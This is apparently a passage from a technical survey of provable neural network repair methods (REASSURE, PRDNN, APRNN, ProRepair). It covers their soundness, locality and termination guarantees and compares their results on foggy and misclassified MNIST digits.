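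Their correction fails at a different corner, (0.2, 0.4), where both neurons are just switching on. The original output there is y = 0, which is allowed, but the correction of −0.3 lowers it to −0.3, which is not. This looks like a slip in the example rather than a flaw in the method, since the linear program also enforces the rule at that corner and would rule out this p. The correction p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ does work. It halves the first neuron's contribution, so the output in the region becomes 2.5x₁ − 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 1.75 at (0.9, 0.9). The largest correction is 1 in both versions, and it can't be smaller because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to 2.

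The transition band is easiest to follow along the line x₂ = 1, where the two versions of p coincide. Fu and Li use γ = 10, and K is 1. The region's edge is at x₁ = 0.5, where the correction is −0.75. At x₁ = 0.48, just outside the region, p is −0.74 and the formula reduces its magnitude by 0.4, which leaves a correction of −0.34 and moves the output from 1.48 to 1.14. At x₁ = 0.46 the correction is zero. Inputs in this band were already correct, and the repair changes their outputs, but the new outputs are still allowed.

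A larger γ makes the strip thinner but also steeper. With γ = 10, the correction of 0.75 fades out over a distance of less than 0.04, so the output there changes about twenty times as fast as x₁. In the original network, it changes as fast as x₁ on one side of the edge and three times as fast on the other. The repaired output is still continuous, but this may matter little for inputs close to an edge, because a small disturbance can move the output by most of the correction, much as it can at one of PRDNN's jumps.

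When two failing regions touch, adding both patches would correct their shared edge twice. REASSURE therefore applies the first correction, p₁, to both regions and then adds p₂ − p₁ on the second region alone, so points there get p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) = p₂. It handles longer lists of regions the same way, with each new correction replacing the one before it.

### What the theorems about the patch guarantee

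Fu and Li's limited-side-effect theorem concerns a network with one specification, whose allowed outputs form a single convex polytope. They prove that there is some number Γ such that, for every γ of at least Γ,

- the output does not change on any linear region that does not touch A, and
- a linear region that touches A and satisfied the specification before the repair still satisfies it afterward.

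The network has finitely many linear regions, so those that don't touch A all lie at least some minimum distance from A, and a large enough γ makes the band too narrow to reach them. In a neighboring region, the correction is complete on the edge of A and zero at the outer edge of the band. The output is allowed at both edges, and Fu and Li use convexity to conclude that it is also allowed in between.

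This is a much stronger kind of guarantee than PRDNN's because it is about outputs, but how much it protects depends on the network. In the two-input example, all four linear regions meet at the point (0.2, 0.4). Every region therefore touches A, so the guarantee of unchanged outputs does not apply to any of them.

The theorem also proves that Γ exists without giving its value, which depends on how close the other regions are. Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound for γ to future work. Someone who patches an image classifier with γ set to 10 can't tell from the theorem whether 10 was large enough and would have to check the repaired network separately.

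For classifiers, the guarantee for neighboring regions has a gap. Suppose REASSURE repairs a region to give all of it the label 7, and the region next to it contains images that N correctly labels 2. The neighbor does not satisfy the rule "the label is 7", so the guarantee does not cover it. Its images may change from 2 to 7, but only inside the thin band.

The proof also has a gap when the network has several outputs. Fu and Li treat the correction as a single number, but each output has its own correction, and small corrections shrink to zero sooner than large ones. Suppose that three outputs must add up to at most 0, that all three are 0 at the edge of A before the patch, and that their corrections there are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The patched outputs add up to 0, which the rule allows. Partway through the band, the formula has shrunk each correction by 0.5, leaving 0.5, 0 and 0. The sum is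 now 0.5, which breaks the rule, and this happens for every γ. If the rules only compare two outputs at a time, as a classifier's do, a large enough γ is sufficient, provided that the patched outputs on A satisfy every comparison by a small margin.

Fu and Li also prove that, for any other ReLU network that satisfies the specification and is affine on A, the largest change REASSURE makes anywhere in the input domain is no greater than the largest change that network makes, if γ is large enough. Unlike PRDNN's theorem, this establishes minimality in behavior, but only for the largest change, not for the average change or the number of inputs affected.

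The comparison also covers only networks that repair all of A. In the example, a user who only wanted to fix the point (0.9, 0.9) could lower the output there from 2.6 to 2, a change of 0.6. REASSURE repairs the whole region, so it changes the output at (1, 1) by 1. Repairing the whole region is usually worthwhile, but the resulting patch is not the smallest possible repair of a single point.

Locality can be exact, with no transition band, if the function is allowed to jump. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repairs controllers that divide the input space into cells and take one fixed action in each. The patch is a small digital circuit that detects when the input lies in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction. Every other cell keeps exactly the action it had. These controllers already jump between cells, so the patch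 sacrifices no continuity. The repair can still affect the vehicle's path outside the repaired cells, because a new action in one cell changes where the vehicle goes next and so which cells it enters later.

### Objections to REASSURE's soundness

A repair method is sound if every network it returns satisfies the specification. Fu and Li claim soundness for REASSURE, and Tao and colleagues dispute it. They describe several cases in which it returns a network that is still wrong:

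- Two points in the same linear region have conflicting specifications. REASSURE does not detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure.
- A failing linear region overlaps two input regions with different specifications, so REASSURE adds two patches on top of each other.
- Two failing linear regions with different specifications share a boundary, where the output may violate both.

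None of these cases contradicts the theorem as Fu and Li state it. They assume one convex set of allowed outputs for everything being repaired, so neither two points nor two neighboring regions can have conflicting requirements. Their completeness proof also depends on this assumption. A patch can always make the output on A constant, and any constant in the allowed set satisfies the requirement.

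But Fu and Li don't keep to this assumption. Their definition of point repair gives each failing input its own correct output, and they test REASSURE on 100 misclassified digits, a set that will normally include many different correct labels. The soundness theorem does not cover that use, so the objection is right about the tool as people would use it, even though the theorem still holds.

Such conflicts are probably rare in image classifiers, because two photographs or digits seldom share a linear region. They are much more likely in a small control network with only a few inputs, where one region can contain many of the listed points.

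The shared-boundary case is partly a problem with the specification. If the two sets of allowed outputs don't overlap, no continuous network can satisfy both, because the output on the boundary would have to be in both sets. A sound method should then report that it can't find a repair.

Tao and colleagues also give a case in which a repair exists but neither PRDNN nor REASSURE finds it. They use the earlier network with neurons a, b and c, whose output is 0.5 for all inputs from 2 to 4. The new specification requires the output to be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. No straight line meets all three requirements, because its value at 3 would be the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45. PRDNN keeps all three points in the same linear region, so its linear program has no solution and it reports failure. REASSURE returns an incorrect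 network. APRNN can find a repair if the user lets the three points fall into different regions.

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) provides similar evidence from robot control. It introduces a competing repair method and compares it with REASSURE. REASSURE enforced the constraints in the repaired regions but made the network perform significantly worse there, and it introduced 500 times more faulty samples than the competing method. Some of the constraints made the allowed output depend on the input, which violates the theorem's assumption of a single fixed set of allowed outputs, so new faults would be expected. The exact ratio deserves some caution because the comparison comes from the developers of the competing method.

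### The cost in network size

The objection about network size applies whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. For a network with n inputs, m outputs and H hidden neurons, Tao and colleagues calculate that each repaired region adds (n + 1)(m + H) + 1 parameters. They patched 500 regions of a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 800 hidden neurons, so each region added 635,851 parameters. The network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710, about 2,117 times its original size. Evaluating a single image then took a minute and 8 GB of GPU memory.

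Fu and Li respond that most of the inequalities defining a region are redundant and that REASSURE can remove them. In a small collision-avoidance network with three inputs, an average of only 3.28 of a region's 125 inequalities were needed, and each patch added 66 parameters to a network of around 3,000. At that rate, patching all 87 failing regions adds about 5,700 parameters, which nearly triples the network's size. PRDNN at most doubles a network's size, however many inputs it repairs. Pruning the inequalities helps, but the number of parameters REASSURE adds still grows with the number of regions.

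The new parts can also hinder later proofs. When Kresse and colleagues used REASSURE on a cruise-control network, the patch added 2,350 parameters and the reported change in behavior was only 1.2%, compared with about 48% for fine-tuning. But the verifier they used for the whole driving system did not support the patched architecture, so they had no proof that the car was safe.

### Patches in feature space

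Fu and Li let the patch start at a hidden layer so that it adds fewer parameters to large networks. They split N into early layers, which turn an input into features, and later layers, which turn the features into an output. REASSURE then treats the later layers as the whole network and the features of the failing input as the input to repair. In their repair of a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with around 60 million parameters, the patch added 500,000 parameters on average, 0.1% of what a patch starting at the pixels would have added.

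The listed inputs still get correct outputs, because the later layers map their features to correct outputs. However, the method loses locality in the input space. The patch is active on one linear region of the later layers and a thin band around it, but the inputs whose features land there need not look alike or lie close together. A photograph that differs from the failing one in nearly every pixel can have features in the patched region, and it will then get the corrected output too, even if that output is wrong for it. The limited-side-effect theorem does not rule this out, because it now applies only to features.

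Fu and Li describe this as a trade-off between how specific the repair is and how many parameters it adds. They suggest that repairing in feature space may be better anyway when there are many failures, because the repair is more likely to generalize. They left a detailed study of these patches to future work.

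## Proofs about inputs the repair never saw

A proof that a repair fixes every listed input can't show that it fixes any other input. For example, a lookup table meets any consistent specification on a finite list of inputs, but it never generalizes because it leaves every other output unchanged.

An ordinary ReLU network can imitate a lookup table arbitrarily closely. For a network with a single input, the function ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1) is a spike, equal to 1 at t = 0 and to 0 beyond t = ±1. Setting t = 1000(x − x₀) and adding a multiple of the spike to N corrects the output at x₀ and leaves the output unchanged at inputs more than 0.001 away. The argument also works for regions, since a lookup table can cover those too.

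So generalization has to come from the form of the repair, such as a change to weights that many inputs share, or from a specification that covers a region, including inputs that nobody listed.

Newer point-repair methods have the same limit. *WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of text transformers by solving a series of optimization problems. If the series converges, the correct label scores higher than every other label by a chosen margin on every input in the repair set. A second set contains inputs that should keep their old labels. The guarantee for this set is only approximate during the repair, so WARP checks it on the actual network at the end. Neither guarantee covers any other input.

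### Splitting the region into linear pieces

PRDNN reduces region repair to point repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with the network from their point-repair example, whose output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at −1. The repair must now keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5.

The boundary at x = 1 splits this interval into two linear pieces, and PRDNN requires an allowed output at both ends of each piece. For the first piece, the requirements are

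- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.4, so Δ₂ is at least −0.2
- at x = 1: −1 − Δ₂ ≥ −0.8, so Δ₂ is at most −0.2

Δ₂ must therefore be −0.2, and the second piece needs no further change. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5.

The network is affine on each piece, so if it is correct at the corners of a piece, it is correct on the whole piece, in any number of dimensions. This depends on decoupling, which keeps the boundaries between the pieces in place.

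Suppose the same band is also right for nearby inputs outside the interval. For inputs between 1.5 and 2, the old output of −1 was wrong, and the new output, between −0.7 and −0.6, is right. But for inputs just below 0.5, the old output was right and the new one is slightly too high. The theorem covers neither the generalization nor the damage, both of which came from a single weight change.

Inside the region, the specification holds at every point, and PRDNN's guarantees about minimality and failure carry over from point repair.

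The solution often lies on the limits, as it does here at −0.4 and −0.8. Wurm points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, and rounding could push an output on the limit just outside the band. The usual remedy is to require a slightly narrower band, but in this example the linear program would then have no solution.

The amount of computation depends on the number of corner points. A network with m neurons is expected to have on the order of mⁿ linear regions in an n-dimensional polytope, and the worst case is exponential. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions along lines for large networks and on planes for medium-sized ones. In 2021 they repaired an aircraft network on ten planes through its five-dimensional input space, which produced over 150,000 corner points.

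Ten planes have no volume in a five-dimensional space, so a proof about them almost certainly doesn't cover a randomly chosen input. When Tao and colleagues used PRDNN to repair two-dimensional pieces sampled from higher-dimensional image regions, the full regions still contained violations.

### Why a linear region contains so few images

REASSURE comes with a proof of generalization because its patch corrects the whole linear region around a failing input, but on images this proof can be almost useless.

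Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment shows roughly how small these regions are. They repaired 100 lines from clean to foggy digits, which required 16,024 corner points, or about 160 per line. Each linear piece contributes its two ends, so a typical line crosses about 80 linear regions. Patching one region would therefore cover, on average, about one eightieth of the way from clear to foggy for a single picture. The same digit in someone else's handwriting would normally be much farther away than that.

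The regions are small because two images share one only if every hidden neuron is on for both or off for both. Suppose each neuron independently has a 99% chance of being in the same state for two similar images. With the 200 hidden neurons of that network, the images would share a region about 13% of the time. With 1,600, as in the largest digit network Tao and colleagues repaired, the chance would be about one in ten million. Real neurons are not independent, so these figures are only a rough illustration of how quickly the chance falls as networks grow.

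Most of the infinitely many images that REASSURE's patch fixes probably differ from the original image only by changes too small to see, so the 0% generalization that Tao and colleagues measured for REASSURE is not surprising.

The same guarantee is much more useful for a small control network. In Fu and Li's three-input collision-avoidance network, all violations of one safety rule fell in 87 linear regions. With one failing input from each region, REASSURE could repair all of these violations.

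### Forcing the region to be linear

APRNN changes the weights so that the whole repair region lies inside one linear region, and then repairs the network at the repair region's corners. It does this without counting the linear regions that the repair region originally contained.

Tao and colleagues demonstrate this on their network with neurons a, b and c, for the interval from 1.5 to 3 where repairing only the endpoints failed. The output there must lie between 0 and 0.4, and neuron b switches on at x = 2. APRNN proceeds as follows:

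1. It picks a reference point, such as x = 1.5, and records which neurons are on. Here c is on, and a and b are off.
2. It solves a linear program for new first-layer weights that give every corner the same pattern. Neuron b becomes ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on at x = 3 instead of x = 2, and c becomes ReLU(0.333x).
3. It solves a second linear program that corrects the outputs at the corners. The output becomes y = 0.2a − 0.5b + 0.6c − 0.2.

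The repaired network outputs 0.1 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, and it is linear between those points. It also satisfies the earlier requirement for inputs between −1.5 and −0.5.

The proof for deeper networks works one layer at a time. A neuron's sum at a point inside the region is a weighted average of its sums at the corners, so if the sum has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign throughout. The first layer is therefore affine on the region, and its outputs form a new polytope whose corners come from the old ones. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

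Any network that APRNN returns obeys the specification on the whole region. If APRNN finds no repair, the failure is less informative than a PRDNN failure because it rules out only repairs with the chosen layers and on/off pattern. A different reference point might still work. Ma and colleagues object that requiring one pattern across the whole region rules out many possible repairs, and that the requirement gets harder to meet as regions become larger or more numerous.

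The running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. A box over the inputs of a five-input aircraft network has 32, and a box that varies 16 pixels has 65,536. In 2023, the 16-pixel repair took Tao and colleagues 13,193 seconds, more than three and a half hours. According to Ma and colleagues, the linear program for a 16-dimensional region has over a billion coefficients and needs 200 GB of memory. A box that varies all 784 pixels of a digit has about 10²³⁶ corners, too many to list.

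What matters is the number of corners a region has, not the dimension of the space it lies in. To repair a network on foggy, rotated 8s, Tao and colleagues took seven rotated copies of each image and repaired the network for every blend of the seven. These blends form a region with only seven corners, even though it lies in a 784-dimensional space.

A blend of two rotated 8s looks like a double exposure, not like an 8 at an angle in between, so the proof doesn't cover the intermediate rotations that a user would probably care about. Regions with few corners take little computation to repair, but they may not contain the images that anyone wants to fix.

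### Bounding the output and splitting the region

ProRepair repairs one bad point at a time, then uses a verifier to check whether the rest of the region is now correct. It uses neither linear regions nor corner lists.

For a single point, Ma and colleagues start with the features that the early layers compute for it. They place a small box around these features and compute a lower bound on how well the later layers satisfy each requirement anywhere in the box. If any bound is negative, they move the box's center toward features with better bounds and try again. Once every bound is at least zero, the later layers are guaranteed to give a correct output for any features in the box. Gradient descent then trains the early layers to move the point's features toward the box's center.

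The target is the center of the box rather than its nearest edge. If the target were the edge, the training signal would shrink to zero along with the distance as the features approached the box, and training could stop with the features just outside.

A region repair repeats the following steps:

1. The verifier computes linear bounds on the network's output over the region.
2. ProRepair takes the input where those bounds look worst and checks whether the network really fails there.
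3. It repairs the real failures with the point method.
4. The verifier bounds the output again. If every requirement now holds throughout the region, ProRepair returns the network.
5. Otherwise it cuts each unresolved box in half and starts the next round.

Splitting the box helps because it tightens the verifier's loose bounds. Suppose a neuron's sum z can be anywhere from −1 to 3. The verifier replaces the ReLU with a straight upper bound, 0.75(z + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If the verifier splits the box so that z ranges from −1 to 1 in one half and from 1 to 3 in the other, the error at z = 0 falls to 0.5 in the first half, and the bound is exact in the second.

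ProRepair cuts a box along one input at a time, choosing the input with the largest product of box width and estimated effect on the output. Cutting along all d inputs at once would give 2ᵈ pieces. ProRepair also has to recheck the boxes that passed earlier, because retraining the shared early layers can make them fail again.

Ma and colleagues prove that any network ProRepair returns satisfies the specification on every region, but they don't prove that it will find such a network. By default, it stops without a repair when the number of boxes exceeds 10,000. Each unsuccessful round adds at least one box, so the procedure always terminates.

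They calculate that the computation required grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer. This estimate treats the number of boxes as a constant, so it applies to an attempt and not to a successful repair, which could need far more than 10,000 boxes in a difficult region. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the retrained early layers change outputs outside the repaired regions.

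PatchPro splits regions too. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* gives a two-input example in which a patch fails on a whole neighborhood, but the repair succeeds after PatchPro bisects the neighborhood. PatchPro can also try to patch adversarial examples outside the known regions, but it may infer the wrong property for them and assign an unsuitable patch.

Another approach checks a grid of inputs and requires a safety margin. If an output changes by at most 2 per unit of input and the grid points are 0.1 apart, no input between them is more than 0.05 from a grid point. An output that clears its limit by 0.1 at every grid point therefore stays within the limit between them. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses this idea to repair the last layer of a barrier certificate, a function that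 helps prove that a controlled system avoids unsafe states. The repair needs only one linear program and no repeated search for failures. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With eleven points per input, a network with five inputs needs 161,051 points.

### Whether the repair loop ever stops

ProRepair is a counterexample-guided repair method. These methods search for an input that violates the specification, change the network to fix all the violations found so far, and search again. If a verifier finds no more violations, the whole region is correct. But each fix can create a new violation elsewhere, so the loop might never end.

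Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study this question in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. They write repair as a robust optimization problem, which means one whose constraints must hold for every value in an infinite set:

minimize J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

Here θ stands for the weights, and J is the quantity the repair should keep small, such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights. The value of s is at least zero exactly when the output is allowed. Each round of the loop solves an easier problem with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far.

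The loop returns an optimal repair whenever it stops. The easier problem has only some of the full problem's constraints, so its best solution is at least as good as the full problem's. If that solution also satisfies the missing constraints, it is optimal for the full problem too.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops for some simple models. If the constraint is linear in the input x, as in linear regression with a linear specification, the worst violation on a polytope can always be found at a corner. Once the loop adds a corner to its list, later repairs must be correct there, so that corner can't be a counterexample again. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the loop must stop. A similar proof covers linear classifiers and single ReLU or sigmoid neurons on boxes.

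These theorems assume that the repair step succeeds in every round, which real tools don't guarantee. Because checking the corners is enough for linear regression, Boetius and colleagues could solve the whole repair problem directly, with a method that finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two error limits, this method repaired 72% of the regression models they tested. The loop-based tool SpecRepair repaired 58%, so it failed to repair about a fifth of the models that could have satisfied the limit.

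For neural networks on an unbounded set of inputs, the loop can run forever even when an easy repair exists. The counterexample to termination uses two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and the outputs

- y₁ = ReLU(θ₁θ₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(θ₁x + θ₂)

The sum y₁ + y₂ must be at least 1 for every real x, and the repair should keep y₁ as small as possible. Setting θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 solves the problem in one step. But if the first counterexample is x = 0, the repair step may choose θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1. Then y₁ is 0, which is optimal, and y₂ is correct at x = 0 but falls to 0 at x = 1. Adding x = 1 to the list of counterexamples can lead to θ₂ = 2, which fails at x = 2. This pattern can continue indefinitely, with each repair optimal for the current list and each new failure at a larger x.

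Whether repair succeeds can also depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns. The theorems for simple models assume that it always returns the worst violation, but most verifiers stop at the first one they find. Suppose that the output is θ − x, which must be at least 0 for x between 0 and 1, and that the repair keeps θ as close to 0 as possible. The worst violation is at x = 1, and fixing it gives θ = 1, which satisfies the requirement for every x in the range. A verifier that stops early might instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, approaching 1/2 but never reaching it. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and violations always remain.

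This rarely seems to matter in practice. When Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier in 2023, they observed no endless loops. Stopping early was faster in 86% of the repairs of a digit classifier and 97% of the repairs of aircraft networks, even though it often took more rounds. Finding the worst violation takes so long that saving a few rounds usually doesn't make up for it.

The case that matters most for neural networks, a bounded set of inputs with a verifier that finds the worst violation, remained open. The proof for simple models doesn't apply because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change. The example of an endless loop doesn't apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded set can't move off to infinity.

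The loop can be proved to stop in a slightly easier version of the problem that adds a safety margin. Suppose every repair clears the limit by at least ε at the listed inputs, and s never changes by more than L per unit of input, whatever weights the repair chooses. A new violation must then be at least ε/L away from every listed input. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop, provided each repair step succeeds. The number of rounds could still be exponential in the input dimension, and the basic loop does not prevent the weights, and therefore L, from growing.

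Later work has mostly avoided the question of whether the repair loop stops. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to systems that choose a sequence of actions. With a verifier, the result is safe if the loop stops, but again there is no general guarantee that it will. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues still cited the 2023 paper to support the claim that repair by fine-tuning loses any guarantee of termination.

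ReachECO, their own method for repairing cell-based controllers, does have such a guarantee. It computes an overestimate of all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting states. If some of these states are unsafe, it looks for a different action that leaves a safe way to continue from every possible next state. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches again, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop in time when it nears an obstacle. The method keeps the constraints from earlier repairs so that a new repair doesn't undo an old one.

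Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure stops and that any controller it certifies is safe from every starting state in the set, including states that no one tested. The certificate may cover only a fixed number of steps, and the procedure can also stop with the answer "unknown". If it searches all available actions, it finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe using its overestimate of the reachable states, but it could still miss a safe repair if that overestimate is too coarse.

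## Experiments on handwritten digits

Foggy digits are the closest thing to a shared benchmark in neural network repair. PRDNN, APRNN, REASSURE and ProRepair have all been tested on them, because the networks are small enough for every method to finish and MNIST-C provides a foggy version of each clean test digit. The results are still hard to compare, since each group of researchers chose its own networks, repair images and layers.

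### Fog lines and fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the first of these experiments in 2021, on a network with three layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The repair set contained up to 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to the same digit under fog, and the network repaired by PRDNN had to classify every point on every line correctly. They repaired the second layer and the third and last layer in separate runs. They didn't repair the first layer because it takes all 784 pixels as input, which gives the linear program too many unknown weights.

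As a baseline, they fine-tuned all the layers on points sampled at random from the same lines, using as many points as PRDNN's corner points (16,024 for 100 lines). They stopped when the network labeled every sampled point correctly. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each gradient descent step. Each cell below gives drawdown, then generalization, in percentage points.

| Lines | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 |
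| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 8.3 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 4.2 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 3.8 / 51.0 | 36.5 / 22.4 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 4.7 / 55.8 | 85.2 / −8.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 3.2 / 60.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 |

With 100 lines, PRDNN's layer-2 repair raised accuracy on foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered it on clean digits from 96.5% to 94.1%.

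But with 25 or more lines, fine-tuning at the lower rate beat the layer-3 repair on both measures. At 100 lines, it gained 17 points more on fog than the layer-2 repair, with 0.8 points more drawdown. It also took 1.6 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for layer 3 and almost 11 minutes for layer 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur understate these results when they write that fine-tuning sometimes generalizes slightly better at the cost of higher drawdown.

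PRDNN's repair is provably right along the whole of each line, while fine-tuning was only checked at 16,024 sampled points. It was right at all of them, but it could still be wrong between them. With about 160 sampled points per line, any wrong stretches are probably short. Someone who just wants a network that reads foggy digits should care more about 17 points of accuracy on new images than about a short wrong stretch on one of 100 lines. The proof would matter more if the lines themselves were the safety requirement.

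Fine-tuning is also sensitive to its settings. At the higher learning rate, it reduced clean accuracy by 31 to 56 percentage points in the runs that finished. The 50-line run timed out after 1,000 passes through the data, and the resulting network classified 11.3% of both the clean and the foggy digits correctly. About 11.3% of the test digits are 1s, so the network probably classified every image as a 1.

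PRDNN has no learning rate to get wrong, but anyone with a few hundred clean digits to test on would notice a 31-point loss and try a lower rate, which takes a few seconds per attempt. PRDNN's choice of layer needs the same kind of check, since drawdown here ranged from 2.4 to 5.9 points depending on the layer.

A second baseline was the same early-stopping, single-layer fine-tuning that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried on the Natural Adversarial Examples. Its drawdown never exceeded 1.9 points, but it got at most 71.3% of the repair points right and gained at most 17.9 points on fog.

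### Ordinary test errors

In 2022 Fu and Li compared REASSURE with retraining, fine-tuning and PRDNN on a different kind of failure, misclassified clean digits. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 98.0% accuracy, so it got about 200 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. They repaired 10, 20, 50 or 100 of these errors and then measured accuracy on the same test set.

The repaired images account for REASSURE's rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0% after 100 repairs, and for its smaller rises after 10, 20 and 50. Subtracting them gives a fairer comparison of the methods. The counts below are for 100 repairs and accurate only to within about ten images, because the published accuracies are rounded.

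| Method | Reported accuracy | Right among the other 9,900 | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 98.0% | 9,800 | |
| REASSURE | 99.0% | 9,800 | 0 |
| Retraining | 99.0% | 9,800 | 0 |
| PRDNN | 96.1% | 9,510 | −290 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 8,090 | −1,710 |

PRDNN's drawdown on images outside the repair set was therefore about 2.9 points. The drawdown calculated from the reported accuracies is only 1.9 points, because those accuracies include the 100 repaired images, which offset part of the loss.

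Retraining did as well as REASSURE, and with 20 or 50 repairs it did slightly better, getting about 20 more images right. It also changed the network's outputs on ordinary data much less than PRDNN did, with an average L∞ difference of 0.008 against 0.092. However, retraining needs the original training data and offers no guarantees.

Near the repaired images, the outputs changed by 0.85 on average after retraining and by 0.25 after a REASSURE repair. The smaller change is expected because REASSURE searches for the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. The right label then probably wins by a very small margin, whereas a retrained network predicts it with high confidence.

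Accuracy after fine-tuning was erratic: 97.6% with 10 repaired images, 78.6% with 20, 67.0% with 50 and 81.9% with 100. It didn't fall steadily as the number of images grew, so the fine-tuning settings probably caused much of the drop in accuracy, as they did in the fog experiment.

This experiment mostly tests how much repair damages the network. The errors of a 98% accurate network tend to be oddly written digits with no flaw in common, so any method had little to generalize to.

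### Removing watermarks

Minimal modification did much worse than any of these when Fu and Li tested it on watermark removal. A watermark is a set of unrelated images that the owner has trained the network to label in a prearranged way, to help recognize stolen copies. Removing it means changing each image's label to any other label. The network had one hidden layer of 150 neurons and 96.8% accuracy on the test digits.

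| Watermark images changed | Accuracy after minimal modification | Accuracy after REASSURE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| 25 | 6.7% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 96.8% |

Changing the label of a single image lowered accuracy by more than nine points. Accuracy in the last three rows is worse than guessing. A network that gave every image the same label would get at least 8.9% right, the share of the rarest digit, so the modification must be systematically moving the network away from correct answers. This may be because the requirement is only that the top-scoring label no longer rank first on the watermark images. A change to the output layer that demotes the top label on 100 strange images may well demote it on ordinary digits too.

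The search kept the weight changes as small as it could, but the average L∞ difference between the two networks' outputs on ordinary digits was 0.955, close to the maximum of 1.

Fu and Li could not get the original code to run, so they tested the modified networks that Goldberger and colleagues had published. A faulty re-run therefore can't explain the result. The task suits patches unusually well, though, because the repair doesn't need to generalize once the watermark images are known. A lookup table would also have removed all the watermarks without any drawdown.

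### Single foggy images

Tao and colleagues used foggy digits again in 2023, but their repair set consisted of 100 individual images rather than lines. They repaired three networks, which they name by number of layers and hidden-layer width. Each cell again gives drawdown followed by generalization, both in points.

| Network | APRNN | PRDNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3×100 | 1.28 / 31.53 | 2.13 / 23.34 |
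| 9×100 | 2.72 / 19.13 | 9.55 / 9.18 |
| 9×200 | 1.38 / 24.69 | 3.92 / 6.55 |

REASSURE had zero drawdown and zero generalization on all three networks, as did the lookup table. But REASSURE took 8 minutes on the smallest network and more than 4 hours on the largest.

APRNN beat PRDNN on both measures every time. On the 9×100 network, PRDNN lost more accuracy on clean digits than it gained on foggy ones, so that repair is worthwhile only if nearly all the digits in use are foggy.

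PRDNN gained about half as much on the 3×100 network as it had in 2021, when it repaired a network of the same design using 100 lines. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also changed different layers. The lines gave the linear program 16,024 points to satisfy, covering every thickness of fog, while the later experiment gave it 100. Building the lines required only the clean original of each foggy digit. If the extra points explain the larger gain, then describing the failures more fully improved generalization more than switching from PRDNN to APRNN, which added 8 percentage points.

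Tao and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits points to the same conclusion. They repaired the 9×100 network for every blend of seven rotated copies of each of five foggy 8s. Before the repair, the network classified about 36% of each of the two generalization sets correctly.

| Repair | Drawdown | Gain on other people's 8s | Gain on finer rotations | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APRNN, all blends | −0.07 | 60.98 | 63.53 | 59 s |
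| PRDNN, sampled flat pieces | −0.07 | 53.97 | 61.50 | 3,834 s |
| APRNN, 500 sampled points | 0 | 48.85 | 52.31 | 88 s |
| REASSURE, 500 sampled points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,958 s |

Repairing all the blends gained 11 or 12 points more than repairing a sample of 500 blends, with the same method and the same five pictures.

After APRNN's repair, accuracy was 97.5% on the other foggy 8s and 99.3% on the finer rotations. These figures may overstate generalization, because every image in both generalization sets is an 8. A network that called every foggy picture an 8 would score 100% on both, and it could still do well on the drawdown set, which contains only clean digits. Testing on foggy 3s and 9s would have shown whether the repaired network does this. Without that test, these gains can't be compared with the gains on all ten foggy digits.

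### Networks without ReLU

All the networks so far use ReLU, but Tao and colleagues also tried APRNN on 3×100 networks with two other activation functions, Hardswish and GELU. Hardswish gives 0 for inputs below −3, returns inputs above 3 unchanged, and follows a curve in between. GELU, which most transformers use, is curved everywhere but comes very close to ReLU far from zero. In every case, APRNN found a repair that satisfied the specification, but the repairs severely damaged the networks.

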